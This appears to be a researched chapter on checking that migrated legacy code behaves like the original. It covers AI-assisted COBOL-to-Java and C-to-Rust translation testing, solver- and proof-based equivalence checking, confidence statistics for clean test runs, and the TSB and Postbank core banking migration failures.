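A team without good test data has to make its own. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the Locksmith Loop, a method American Express developed to do this for COBOL.

The COBOL is first translated by a migrator, a conventional program that follows fixed rules and writes one Java method for each COBOL paragraph (a named block of code). Another tool makes a version of the COBOL that runs on ordinary computers, with mocks for its files, databases and calls to other programs. A test case consists of starting values for the program's variables and the replies that the mocks will give. Six algorithms then search for cases that reach new branches:

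- Pairwise testing tries every pair of values for any two inputs, such as each status code with each record type.
- Three-way testing does the same for every combination of three.
- Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each input, such as an amount of money, into equal bands and takes one value from each.
- Adaptive random testing picks the input that is least like those already tried.
- MAP-Elites sorts runs by their general pattern, such as an early exit after an error, and keeps the best case of each kind.
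- UCB1 learns which values tend to open new branches. It picks the value with the highest *x̄* + *c*√(ln *t* / *n*), where *x̄* is the average number of new branches the value has opened, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *t* is the number of steps so far, and *c* sets how strongly the search favours values it has seldom tried.

The loop pools the results and searches again until two sweeps in a row add nothing. On the team's programs, all six algorithms stalled within two or three branches of each other, which suggests that the programs were the obstacle, not the choice of algorithm. For example, a paragraph might run only after several earlier ones had each set a variable in a particular way.

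At that point an AI agent proposes a change to the programs. The change may let the tester set a value that would normally come from outside, or insert a call that forces the blocked paragraph to run. The tools make the same change in the COBOL and the Java, and the search resumes from the newly reachable code. The loop keeps a change only if it adds coverage and the two programs still agree. Otherwise it undoes the change and does not try that paragraph again, so the process always ends.

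The parity gate, a deterministic program, checks whether the old and new programs behave the same, and the agent cannot overrule its result. It compares which paragraphs each program entered, its sequence of interactions with the mocks, and the final values of its variables. If any of these differ, the agent may propose a fix in the migrator, which also prevents the same fault elsewhere in the translation.

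The team tried the loop on two open-source programs and one internal program that resembles a production system:

| Program | Lines of COBOL | Paragraphs reached | Branches reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller open-source program | 430 | 16 of 16 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) |
| Larger open-source program | 924 | 24 of 25 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) |
| Internal program | 4,114 | 135 of 142 | 397 of 432 (91.90%) |

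The tests reached nearly all the paragraphs in both open-source programs, which the paper's abstract describes as nearly complete coverage, but they missed a quarter of the branches in the larger one. In the internal program, the input search reached 110 paragraphs, and the matched changes allowed it to reach another 25. The Java agreed with the COBOL in all 166 runs of that program, and the loop needed no human help. On the 924-line program, a person had to step in when the agent failed to apply what it had learned from one blocked path to a similar one.

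A score of 166 out of 166 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the loop repaired the translation whenever a case revealed a difference. The score means that no known difference remained, and is not an estimate of how the Java would do on new cases. A forced path also skips the normal route to a paragraph, which may contain another fault.

The mocks leave further gaps because both programs receive the same prepared replies. If a mock misrepresents the real database, both programs will go wrong in the same way and still match. The team used PostgreSQL and RabbitMQ in place of the original databases and message queues, so the tests provide little evidence of how the port would work with the originals. The reference copy may also be wrong. COBOL running on an ordinary computer may sort in ASCII order, so a port could match it perfectly and still differ from the mainframe. Ferenczi and colleagues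 list other things the gate does not check, including values that change partway through a run, differences in floating-point rounding, and errors that only Java can raise. They do not consider the tests sufficient to approve a migration.

A second American Express paper, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026), measured how much such a gate can miss in a program of 33,429 lines. It no longer relied on forced paths, and counted a branch only if a test reached it from the program's normal starting point. Its 849 tests covered 78.1% of the branches. The first 50 reached 47.8%, and the last 449 added less than ten percentage points. The work exposed 61 faults, and after repairs the Java matched the COBOL on every test.

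The team then planted 450 faults in the Java, one at a time, and the gate detected 47.6% of them. It caught every deleted write and every deleted call in the code that the tests ran, but none of the rounding or precision faults. A port that rounded the savings interest instead of truncating it might therefore have passed. The comparison also left out the contents of 36,362 writes and the details of 44,993 requests to outside programs, so it could have missed a wrong amount in any of them.

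### Agents that look for differences

Another approach is to have one agent look for errors in another's code. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ACToR, a system that translates C, an older language prone to memory errors, into Rust, which prevents most of them. The first agent writes a Rust version that passes 15 starting tests. The second reads both programs and looks for inputs that make them behave differently, partly by building a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates large numbers of inputs. Each such input becomes a permanent test, and the first agent has to repair the translation. By default, the agents go through ten rounds and add three tests in each.

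On six small programs, the loop raised the share of hidden, hand-written tests that the translations passed from 89.2% to 98.2%. A stronger model without the loop reached 94.7%. The main trial used 57 command-line tools averaging 478 lines. Li and colleagues also compared ACToR with a similar pair of agents in which the second tried only to increase coverage, running each system's translations on the other's tests. ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the other system's tests, while the other system's translations passed 58.4% of ACToR's.

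That gap partly reflects the difficulty of the tests, since ACToR's second agent was trying to write hard ones. But even with a similar budget on the six small programs, the coverage-seeking agents still passed only 42.4% of ACToR's tests. Looking for disagreement seems a better use of money than looking for code that no test has run. ACToR cost $1,634 for the 57 programs, about twice as much as its rival, and took roughly two and a half hours for each. Its translations still failed at least one of the rival's tests on 23 programs. It also handles only stand-alone programs that do one thing at a time and give the same output on every run, which excludes many banking systems.

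To help locate faults in a translation, *SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates one function at a time, links it back into the original C program, and runs all the tests on the combined program. If a test fails, the fault is probably in the function just replaced. This method depends on good tests, and many old programs have few. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), a project at Intel, used an agent to write tests for 68 C libraries before any translation. The tests covered 88.28% of branches on average, at a median cost of $4.20 per library.

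COBOL is harder for language models because they have seen less of it. In *SEDCoT*, Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) translated 319 short COBOL programs, half of them no longer than 32 lines, into C. A language model proposes some of the tests, and symbolic execution, which works out what input would send a program down each path, supplies the rest. The model then uses the tests that fail to repair its translation. Before the last repair attempt, delta debugging shrinks each failing input to a small one that still fails, much as McKeeman's system did.

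The researchers tested the translations of each program on about 500 altered inputs. Translations by the four models, all small or old by current standards, passed between 28.7% and 39.3% of these tests on average when the models worked alone, and between 57.9% and 71.8% with SEDCoT. No translation passed every test for its program. Many of the inputs contained stray control characters or were cut short, so the translations might score higher on clean records. But a bank's old program may also have to handle damaged records, and its response to them is part of its observable behaviour.

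Shrinking the inputs with delta debugging raised GPT-4o-mini's final score from 58.6% to 71.8%. Coverage was again a poor guide to how useful tests were for repair. Tests from symbolic execution reached slightly fewer branches than the model's own tests, but repairs based on them scored 66.3%, compared with 54.7% for repairs based on the model's tests.

Several of the failures came from coding habits that are normal in C but wrong for COBOL. One COBOL program read its input by character position, while the C version split it at the spaces. In another program, the COBOL loop checked its stopping condition before starting, so it never ran, but the C loop ran once.

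### How much a clean run proves

If two programs match on every test, they may still differ on a case that nobody tried. Suppose they disagree on a fraction *p* of live transactions, and testers pick *n* transactions independently and at random. The chance of seeing no mismatch is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest mismatch rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

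If 1,000,000 test cases produce no mismatch, testers can say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is no higher than about 3 per million. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. At that rate, a bank with 10 million transactions a day could still have up to about 30 wrong ones a day, or nearly 11,000 a year, though the true number may be zero. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30 million cases without a mismatch.

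The rule does not apply to the 166 runs of the Locksmith Loop, because the search selected them to reach unusual code and the team repaired the translation along the way. A similar problem arises whenever testers fix a mismatch, because the fix changes the port. The changed port should pass all the old cases again, but those cases helped shape it, so testers need a fresh sample to estimate how often it still goes wrong.

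The assumption most likely to fail is that the cases are independent and representative. A million transactions from one Tuesday in March test many balances but only one date, so they do not test the year-end run or 29 February. If a port gets every transaction wrong on leap day, the bank will have 10 million errors that day. Averaged over four years, that is about 6,800 a day, more than 200 times the limit that the March sample seemed to guarantee. A sample drawn evenly from all four years would include about 680 leap-day transactions and reveal the fault, but few owners will run two systems in parallel for four years.

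Testers can avoid this problem by setting the clock in both programs to the dates that matter and sampling each kind of event separately. The rule of three then applies to each sample. A thousand leap-day cases without an error put an upper bound of 0.3% on the leap-day error rate, which could still mean 30,000 wrong transactions that day. The team also has to know which events to test. A tester who didn't know that the state pension should rise at 80 would have no reason to set the clock to a pensioner's eightieth birthday.

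## Can equivalence be proved?

A proof of equivalence would cover every input, including rare ones, such as a leap day, that a million tests can miss. Tools can now produce such proofs for small programs, often with an AI model writing the proof. But a proof applies to a mathematical model of the two programs, and it uses the old program as the standard for correctness.

### Why no method works for every pair

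In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop and stops if the procedure predicts that it will run forever. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it could not work for every program.

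No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. For any program *P*, we can write two others. The first prints 7. The second runs *P*, discards its output, and prints 7 once *P* has stopped. These two are equivalent exactly when *P* stops, so a procedure that decided equivalence for every pair could also decide whether any given program stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this.

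No method can always give an answer and always be right about whether two programs are equivalent, but some pairs can still be proved equivalent. For example, a line of algebra proves that adding a number to itself gives the same result as doubling it, for every number. A practical tool therefore has three possible verdicts: proved, refuted by an example, or undecided.

Sometimes a computer can test every possible input. At a fixed interest rate, the savings program has about 100 million possible balances between zero and £1 million, which a modern machine can work through quickly. With 10,000 possible rates there are a trillion cases, and a program that also reads each customer's history has far too many cases to list.

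### Checking the translation instead of the translator

Compiler researchers faced this problem long before AI models wrote code. A compiler is a large program that changes often, and proving that it will translate every program correctly takes years of work. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which instead proves each translation correct after the compiler produces it. If the compiler mistranslates one program, the proof fails for that program, but the proofs for other programs still hold.

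Translation validation suits language models well. As Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) point out in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, a language model does not follow an algorithm that anyone could verify in advance. Translation validation doesn't require anyone to trust the model, only the program that checks the proof and the definitions the proof uses.

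### Asking a solver about the penny

Many validators begin with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of specific values. At each branch, it follows both paths and records the condition for taking each one. This produces a set of formulas for what the program returns in every case. A solver then searches for inputs that make the formulas for the old and new programs disagree. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver can show that none exists, it has proved the two sets of formulas equivalent.

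In the savings program, 2% a year divided by 365 is 1/18,250 a day. A balance of *b* pence therefore earns *b*/18,250 pence, which the old program cuts to a whole number. A port that rounds adds half a penny before cutting, which is the same as adding 9,125 to *b*. In the standard input language for solvers, the question is:

```
(declare-const b Int)
(assert (>= b 0))
(assert (distinct (div b 18250) (div (+ b 9125) 18250)))
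(check-sat)
```

The third line is a query for a balance at which the two payments differ. They differ whenever dividing *b* by 18,250 leaves a remainder of 9,125 or more. A balance of £1,400 is a counterexample. It is 140,000 pence, or 7 × 18,250 with 12,250 left over, so the old program pays 7p and the port pays 8p. The smallest counterexample is £91.25, on which the old program pays nothing and the port pays 1p. Half of all balances are counterexamples, but the £1,460 balance that misled the tester earlier is not, because it leaves no remainder.

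If the port also cuts off the fraction, the solver reports that no such balance exists, and the bank has a proof of equivalence for every balance of zero or more. The second line of the query excludes negative balances, which can hide a fault. Java can drop a fraction by rounding towards zero or by rounding down. Both turn 7.67p into 7p, but on an account overdrawn by £1,400 the interest is −7.67p, which becomes −7p when rounded towards zero and −8p when rounded down. COBOL rounds towards zero, so a port that rounds down would pass the query and overcharge customers with overdrafts.

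Solvers are particularly good at finding mistakes at boundaries. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives the example of a tax program that charges 24% on incomes up to and including $191,950, and 32% above that. A faulty translation has "less than" where the original has "less than or equal to". Tests at $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000 all pass. The solver returns an income of exactly $191,950, on which the original charges $46,068 and the translation charges $61,424.

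### Refinement and undefined behaviour

Most translation validators prove refinement, which is weaker than equivalence. A port refines the old program if it can do only what the old program was allowed to do. Refinement and equivalence differ when the language allows more than one behavior. C's standard sorting function, for example, may put equal items in any order. If a program uses it to sort accounts by balance, a port that always lists the older of two accounts with equal balances first is a correct refinement, even if the old program, as compiled, always listed the newer one first. By Hyrum's law, somebody may depend on the old order.

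C goes further with undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest number a signed integer can hold, and assigns the program no meaning at all. Suppose a C program keeps a daily total in pence in a 32-bit signed integer, whose limit is £21,474,836.47. Adding one more penny is undefined. On most machines the compiled program continues with a total of −£21,474,836.48, and the accounts department may have learned years ago that a negative total means the day's batch was too large. Formally, though, there is no behaviour to preserve, so a Rust port could crash or print any total and still refine the C.

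The language's specification is missing here too, because the C standard deliberately does not define what happens in this overflow, partly so that compilers can produce faster code. The only record of what happens is the compiled program, since a different compiler may treat the overflow in the same C source differently.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) counted any Rust result as consistent wherever the C was undefined, a rule that can excuse almost anything. One of the programs was `uniq`, a standard command that removes repeated lines from text. Its C version adds zero to a null pointer on every input it reads, which the C17 standard leaves undefined. When an AI-written Rust version crashed, Hassnain could not count the crash as a defect, even though no user of `uniq` would accept a replacement that crashes.

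An owner who wants to keep what the system actually does should compare the port with the program built by the compiler in use, because a proof against the C source leaves out behavior that depends on the compiler.

### What current tools can prove

*RustAssure*, by Bai and Palit (2025), symbolically executes each C function and its AI-written Rust version, then compares the formulas for their outputs. The researchers tested it on five C codebases with 176 functions. GPT-4o, now an old model, translated 89.8% of the functions into Rust that compiled, and 72% of the output values from those functions (one function can have several) had matching formulas. The other 28% were not necessarily wrong, because RustAssure draws each formula as a diagram and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other, without using a solver to check whether they are equivalent.

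In the two codebases that Bai and Palit checked by hand, 85.7% and 88.2% of the functions their method flagged were faulty. One faulty function sets a buffer's size. The C version always stores the new size, but the Rust version stored it only if the old size was not zero.

*CINDER*, a Vanderbilt University thesis on C-to-Rust translation, combines a solver with differential testing. It models numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real machines do, so its proofs and counterexamples reflect overflow. For the tests, it reports a pass rate with an exact confidence interval, the same kind of calculation as the rule of three. It merges the proofs and test results into one confidence score. This is convenient for ranking models, but an owner deciding whether to switch to the port should look at the solver's results and the test results separately, because one genuine counterexample shows that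 the port differs from the original, however many tests it passed.

Other researchers have a language model write the proof and use a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, to accept or reject it. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with the proof assistant Lean in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*. LLVM is a toolkit shared by many compilers, which translate C, Rust and other languages into its intermediate language and then rewrite the result to run faster. The researchers' tool, Trivet, checks those rewrites. It outlines a proof for the model to complete and, at the same time, asks the model for a counterexample. Lean checks whichever the model produces.

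The test set held 148 rewrites, half of them wrong. Trivet proved all 74 of the correct ones, refuted 73 of the 74 wrong ones, and left one undecided. Alive2, the leading tool that relies on a solver alone, attempted 30 of the correct rewrites and proved 20 within two hours each. For example, it failed to show that dividing one 32-bit whole number by another, then multiplying the result by the divisor, never gives more than the original number, which Trivet proved in less than six minutes. The solver breaks such arithmetic into individual bits, which obscures the algebra.

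Loops need an extra step, because a proof has to cover any number of passes. The model looks for an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Take a loop that divides *x* by *b* through repeated subtraction, with *q* counting the subtractions so far. The invariant is that

*q* + ⌊*x*/*b*⌋

never changes, where the half-brackets mean "drop the fraction". Each pass adds 1 to *q* and takes 1 from the other term. When *x* falls below *b*, the other term is zero and *q* is the answer, whether the loop ran twice or a billion times.

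The rewrite that Trivet left undecided replaces a loop that adds *x* to a running total *n* times with the single multiplication *x* × *n*. The two differ only when *n* is zero and *x* is a "poison" value, LLVM's marker for the result of a meaningless operation. In that case the loop never uses *x* and returns zero, but the multiplication returns poison. Trivet did not find this case in any of its five attempts.

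These rewrites are fragments within one language. Kim and colleagues took on whole translations from C to Rust with a tool called R2C2, in which AI agents write proofs for another proof assistant, Rocq. The tool first compiles both programs to LLVM's intermediate language, so that it can describe them in the same terms. The researchers also ran RustAssure and an older validator, VERT, on the same 519 translations:

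| Tool | Proved or passed | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 (93.6%) | 26 (5.0%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| VERT | 158 (30.4%) | 132 (25.4%) | 229 (44.1%) |
| RustAssure | 147 (28.3%) | 74 (14.3%) | 298 (57.4%) |

Only R2C2 proves equivalence for every permitted input when it passes a translation. The other two tools check a limited number of inputs or loop iterations. R2C2's developers made this comparison, but they also report unflattering details about their tool, including that only three of its 26 counterexamples were genuine translation errors. One of the three involves a text of over four billion characters, which few testers would try. The C program stores the text's length in a 32-bit integer, so given 2³² + 3 characters, it records a length of 3 and continues, while the Rust program crashes.

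Kim and colleagues call the other 23 counterexamples false alarms because the C code's behavior was undefined on those inputs. In 20 of them, a signed integer overflowed. Yet in each case the compiled C had a definite behavior, and the Rust behaved differently. An owner who has no specification other than the compiled program should read every one of these counterexamples, even though a researcher who takes the C standard as the authority would treat them as noise.

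The programs were also small, averaging 13.3 lines. R2C2 took an average of 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per program, and the time grew with length and the number of loops. The largest trial was an image compression library of 312 lines, where the proofs for reading and writing files took 12.6 and 7.0 hours. That is reasonable for an important calculation, but all of these programs are far smaller than a banking system with millions of lines.

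Equivalence is easier to prove for programs that must be simple. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) translated 115 small C programs that run inside the Linux kernel into Rust, and proved 109 of the translations equivalent to the originals. It partly proved three more, and the remaining three were too complex for the tool to finish. Linux loads such a program only if it can confirm that the program will stop, so Turing's obstacle hardly arises.

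### What a proof can leave out

Someone has to tell the tool which inputs the proof should cover. R2C2's user can require, for example, that a number is positive or that a list is not empty, and Kim and colleagues chose these limits by hand for each program. They could read a 13-line program and see what it was for, but the owner of a legacy system may not know whether a balance can be negative. If the owner wrongly assumes that it cannot, the proof will not cover overdrawn accounts.

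A check can also pass without comparing anything. VERT uses a model checker, which explores every execution up to a set number of loop passes. Hassnain examined 90 translations that VERT had recorded as passing this check and found that, in the released version, the checker never reached the line that compares the two programs. One of the 90 computes hexagonal numbers, *n*(2*n* − 1). For *n* = 3, the C program returns 15 and the Rust translation returns 9. Planting faults, as American Express did, would expose this kind of failure, but Hassnain surveyed 34 C-to-Rust systems and found that only Heimdall's makers had done so.

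Equivalence proofs often cover loops only partly. Kim and colleagues ran VERT with a limit of 14 passes, so a nightly job that loops over every account would be covered for only the first 14 accounts. Trivet has no such limit, but it accepts only loops of one simple form and doesn't handle memory or decimal fractions. Blain notes that there is no general method for finding loop invariants.

Memory makes equivalence difficult to prove because languages arrange the same data differently. C passes a list as an address and leaves the program to keep track of the length, while Rust stores the address, length and capacity together. R2C2 needs a separate definition that maps each arrangement to the same abstract list.

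Calls to outside code need definitions too. Kim and colleagues described 25 C library functions and 49 Rust ones by hand, and a mistake in one of those descriptions could make a proof worthless. RustAssure replaces each outside call with an unknown value, so it can examine a function on its own, but it ignores what the call really does. The mocks in differential testing have the same weakness.

### COBOL

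Equivalence is hardest to prove for mainframe programs. A proof needs an exact mathematical definition of the language, and mainframe COBOL has no complete definition that also covers its middleware (the databases and transaction software the programs depend on). *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025), which describes a checker for IBM's AI translator, calls verifying the full meaning of the COBOL "infeasible". Instead, the checker confirms that the Java reads and writes the same variables and makes matching calls to the middleware. A port that rounded the savings interest would pass, since it writes the same variable.

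Blain's tool, Ironproof, translates COBOL to Python by fixed rules and uses a solver to try to prove the two versions equivalent. Blain has a financial interest in the tool but reports its failures in detail. Of 2,345 COBOL programs, it proved 606 (25.8%) equivalent to their translations, partly verified 101, refuted none, and failed on 75 because of its own faults. The other 1,563 had no output that it could turn into a formula, because they relied on files, databases, loops or text handling.

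In 540 of the 606 proofs, the program takes no input and always does the same thing, so a single run would have been enough to check equivalence. Only 14 involve an output that depends on an input the solver can vary. Blain also tried Ironproof on 75 business programs from two public collections, from Amazon and IBM, but it could not model any of them from start to finish.

Blain used a real COBOL compiler to run 49 programs that an earlier version of Ironproof had proved equivalent, and 24 gave a different answer from the Python. This was mainly because the tool treats numbers as exact fractions of unlimited length, whereas COBOL cuts a number to fit the field that stores it. The tool also does not model the word `ROUNDED`. Both versions of the savings line would therefore become the same formula, with an answer of 7.67p, and the solver could not distinguish paying 7p from paying 8p. Blain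 has not repeated the comparison with the current version, and describes a proof from the tool as a filter that cannot replace running the real program.

A better model of COBOL's fields would fix this fault. The bank could also write such a model by hand for one important calculation, as in the query above, and test it against the mainframe. For now, that is a more realistic use of proof than covering a whole system.

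### Proof and the bugs in the original

A perfect proof of equivalence guarantees that the port has every bug in the original. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst instruct their agent to reproduce incorrect behaviour rather than fix it. They measure success by agreement with the C code, and say that true correctness is unknowable because it depends on what the original programmers intended.

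When a proof fails, the counterexample shows that two programs differ but not which one is wrong. Dasu and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly. Two of their C programs were meant to record the name of a running command, which can take up 16 bytes, but a coding mistake limited them to eight, so they cut off longer names. The natural Rust version returned the whole name. An equivalence checker would reject that version, and an automatic repair could put the bug back.

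Heimdall therefore uses a language model to classify each counterexample as a translation error or a possible bug in the original C. The tool repairs the Rust in the first case, and stops and reports the possible bug in the second. The researchers confirmed nine bugs this way, two of which leaked secret memory addresses, and the original developers have fixed eight. The final proofs exclude runs that trigger certain declared failures, so that the Rust does not have to reproduce those failures.

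This works because some requirements apply to every program, whatever its purpose. No program should publish memory it never filled in, or use the result of a failed read as data. Dasu and colleagues say that, without a specification, their tool cannot check whether a program matches its author's intent beyond such requirements. Paying 7p violates none of them. A solver can prove that the Java pays the same as the COBOL on every balance the bank will ever hold, but that proof would be just as valid if the programmer had left a word out of the COBOL by mistake.

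## What went wrong when banks replaced their core systems?

A bank's core system holds its accounts, adds the interest and records every payment. Forgotten rules seem to have played a small part at most in two of the most public failed replacements, at TSB in Britain and Postbank in Germany, although they should have caused these failures if they were the usual reason that replacements fail. TSB transferred its customers' balances correctly, but many customers then could not log in. Postbank fell far behind with its customers' requests.

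### TSB's switch in April 2018

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to Sabadell's own platform, Proteo. Sabadell expected the move to save about £160 million a year. It had already moved seven banks to Proteo, but TSB needed a new British version, Proteo4UK. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, built it with 85 subcontractors.

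Two British regulators later investigated TSB: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how banks treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees banks' soundness. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines, and almost everything else over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. A gradual move would have cost more and stopped customers from seeing all their accounts in one place, and TSB believed that Lloyds was against it. But once the data had moved, TSB had practically no way to return to the Lloyds system.

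TSB opened its new platform on Sunday evening. By 7pm it had shut down online banking because about 40 customers had reported seeing somebody else's finances. On Monday only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, and 59% of the payments attempted there failed. Callers who reached the phone system waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. In the branches, the software staff used at the counter kept crashing.

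TSB's IT crash locked out nearly 2 million customers, according to White and Withers (2019) in Reuters' *TSB and parent Sabadell heavily criticised for IT crash*. Criminals exploited the confusion, and their attacks peaked at 70 times the normal level, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*. TSB received 225,492 complaints, paid £32.7 million in redress, and did not return to normal until December. Tech Monitor's *TSB's Slaughter and May Report* gives the total cost as £366 million. The FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620.

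### Why customers could not log in

Proteo4UK ran in two data centres at once, so that either could take over if the other failed. A device called a load balancer sent each customer to one centre, which checked the password and opened a session, a temporary record that the customer had logged in. That centre was supposed to handle everything the customer did until logging out. Because of wrong settings, some later requests went to the other centre, which had no session for that customer. The customer then saw a message that the session had expired or was not valid.

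A fault like this can look minor in a quick check. Suppose that one request in ten goes to the wrong centre. A tester who sends a single request will probably see nothing wrong, but a customer who needs 20 requests to check a balance and pay a bill will get through with a probability of only

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

TSB had planned to test both centres together under a heavy load. It had no separate copy of the platform for such tests, so it would have had to use the live one and take its cash machines out of service for three to four hours. SABIS proposed testing one centre instead, and TSB agreed. TSB's staff reasoned that if one centre could carry the load, two could carry it easily. That was a fair argument about capacity, but testing one centre could not show whether users would be sent to the wrong centre when both were running. Nobody documented the decision or took it to the committee responsible,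 and in the final test report managers were told to expect better performance in live use than in the test. The FCA concluded that a test with both centres would probably have found the fault.

### What TSB tested, and what it ran out of time for

TSB did a great deal of testing, but left gaps in most kinds of it:

| Test | What TSB did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Staff worked through tens of thousands of cases, some with real customer data | Some functions, which TSB postponed until after the switch |
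| Repeat tests after code changes | Spread them among other tests | The separate round that its plan required |
| Data transfer | Repeated trial transfers and dress rehearsals | A clean trial transfer before the rehearsals began |
| Performance | Simulated heavy use of one data centre | Heavy use of both centres together |
| Live pilot | More than 1,600 employees used the platform | Use on anything like the scale of 5.2 million customers |

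Most of these gaps came from the timetable. Sabadell had announced that the move would happen by the end of 2017, and TSB planned backwards from that date. By September 2017 TSB had little chance of meeting it. A consultancy projected that the functional tests would run into May 2018 at the current rate, or to the end of February if TSB cut them to 38,848 cases. TSB's new plan had slightly more cases than that and scheduled nearly all of them to finish by Christmas. Nearly a month before its board approved this plan, the bank had told the public that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. Two weeks before the switch, its executives asked the team that oversaw risk to wind up its work so that it wouldn't distract from the preparations.

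TSB and its own investigators disagree about how ready the platform was. The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB hired to review the failure, counted 4,424 open defects when the system went live, as Tech Monitor reports. TSB counted 4,396 but said that only 98 concerned the move. The law firm replied that TSB had wrongly excluded several major categories. TSB (2019) emphasised the fault in the data centres, which SABIS was supposed to make identical, and pointed out that its board had relied on assurances from executives and suppliers. The FCA traced the technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding, but also criticised the timetable and the board's failure to question it. The data centre fault explains the failed logins well, but not why TSB had prepared only for a much smaller incident when it could not return to its old system.

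### TSB's missing specification

TSB could not copy the old rules, because Proteo4UK was a different product and not a port of Lloyds' code. The bank had to write down what it needed and compare that with what Proteo already did. It divided the work into about 150 "dossiers", each covering one part of how the bank worked, and a senior executive had to approve each one. The comparison found 115 differences between British and Spanish banking and another 296 broad gaps between TSB's needs and the platform. This specification recovery ran months late, partly because nobody had made clear how much detail the documents required. TSB approved its main plan before the work was finished.

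The more serious gap was in the documents for the new system. SABIS's contract required it to supply designs for the infrastructure, but in 2017 TSB agreed to accept records of the configuration instead. In February 2018 TSB stopped insisting on a complete set of those too. Configuration records describe what somebody built, so, like characterization tests, they can include errors without identifying them as errors.

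TSB did not check the settings itself, because the task was large and seemed unlikely to find a mistake. Comparing the two centres' settings might still have exposed differences between them, but it would have missed any mistake that the suppliers made in both.

### Changed rules at TSB

Some of TSB's rules changed when it moved to its new platform. Customers with power of attorney over a relative's account could normally see it only in a branch. After the move, 440 closely linked customers, including some with power of attorney, could see each other's data online. Another 138 people who were allowed to use some of a business's accounts could see all of them. These are good examples of drift because the software ran without an error but granted access that the old arrangement had refused. The FCA does not say whether someone forgot the rule, wrote it down wrongly or made a coding mistake.

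The data transfer went much better. TSB says that every account arrived correct "to the penny", and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) also reports that the transfer succeeded. Even so, some customers saw wrong past balances or could not find their mortgage, and about 60,000 had payments in or out that showed up late. Some paid twice because the bank's website reported an error after their first payment had gone through.

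A comparison with the old system could have caught the changed access rules. Testers would have needed to log in as the same customer on both platforms and list every account that each one displayed, taking care to include powers of attorney and business users. The staff pilot was much less likely to find the fault. If the 440 were the only people it could affect, and staff resembled other customers, the chance that a pilot of 1,600 people included even one of them was about

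1 − (1 − 440/5,200,000)¹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

Differential testing would probably have missed the login fault, however, if testers had sent requests one at a time or used a single data centre. Parallel running could have caught it if the copied traffic had included logins and passed through the same load balancer at full volume. That would have required Lloyds' cooperation and a way to stop the new platform from repeating payments. The test that TSB cancelled would have been far less demanding, requiring only a few hours without cash machines.

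### Postbank's backlog

Deutsche Bank took over Postbank, a German retail bank, in stages from 2008. Moving Postbank to Deutsche Bank's platform meant transferring 50 billion records for more than 12 million customers, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *Sewing*. Deutsche Bank did this in four waves. In the last, at the start of July 2023, it moved 4 million contracts belonging to 2 million customers, according to The Star's *Deutsche Bank set to finalise Postbank IT integration project this weekend* (2023). The bank then announced that it had completed the move successfully, according to Computer Weekly's *Deutsche Bank completes migration of millions of Postbank customers*.

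But the German financial regulator, BaFin (2023), described considerable disruption for the bank's customers since the turn of the year. Online banking failed at times, and customers struggled to reach anyone by phone. Postbank was slow to close accounts, repay savings and release money to heirs. The worst problems concerned accounts protected from seizure, which let debtors keep enough to live on when a creditor takes the rest. The law sets deadlines for opening these accounts, and a delay could leave someone without money for food or rent.

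Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said the bank had underestimated how many enquiries the move would cause and had assigned too few people to answer them. It added 400 to 500 staff. BaFin appointed a monitor in September 2023 to make sure the bank cleared its backlog, and osna.fm's *Deutsche Bank Ends Bafin Oversight of Retail Banking* reports that the monitor has since left.

A modest shortage of staff can cause long delays even if the software processes every request correctly. If 1,000 requests arrive each working day and staff can handle 900, the backlog reaches 10,000 after 100 working days, and a new request then waits about 11 working days.

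On the public evidence, Postbank's failure was mainly one of management, with some faults in its online services. Neither BaFin nor Sewing blamed damaged data or a forgotten business rule. This evidence is weaker than the FCA's long account of TSB, because BaFin described the effects on customers, not the technical causes. A missing step in the new software could also have slowed the staff down.

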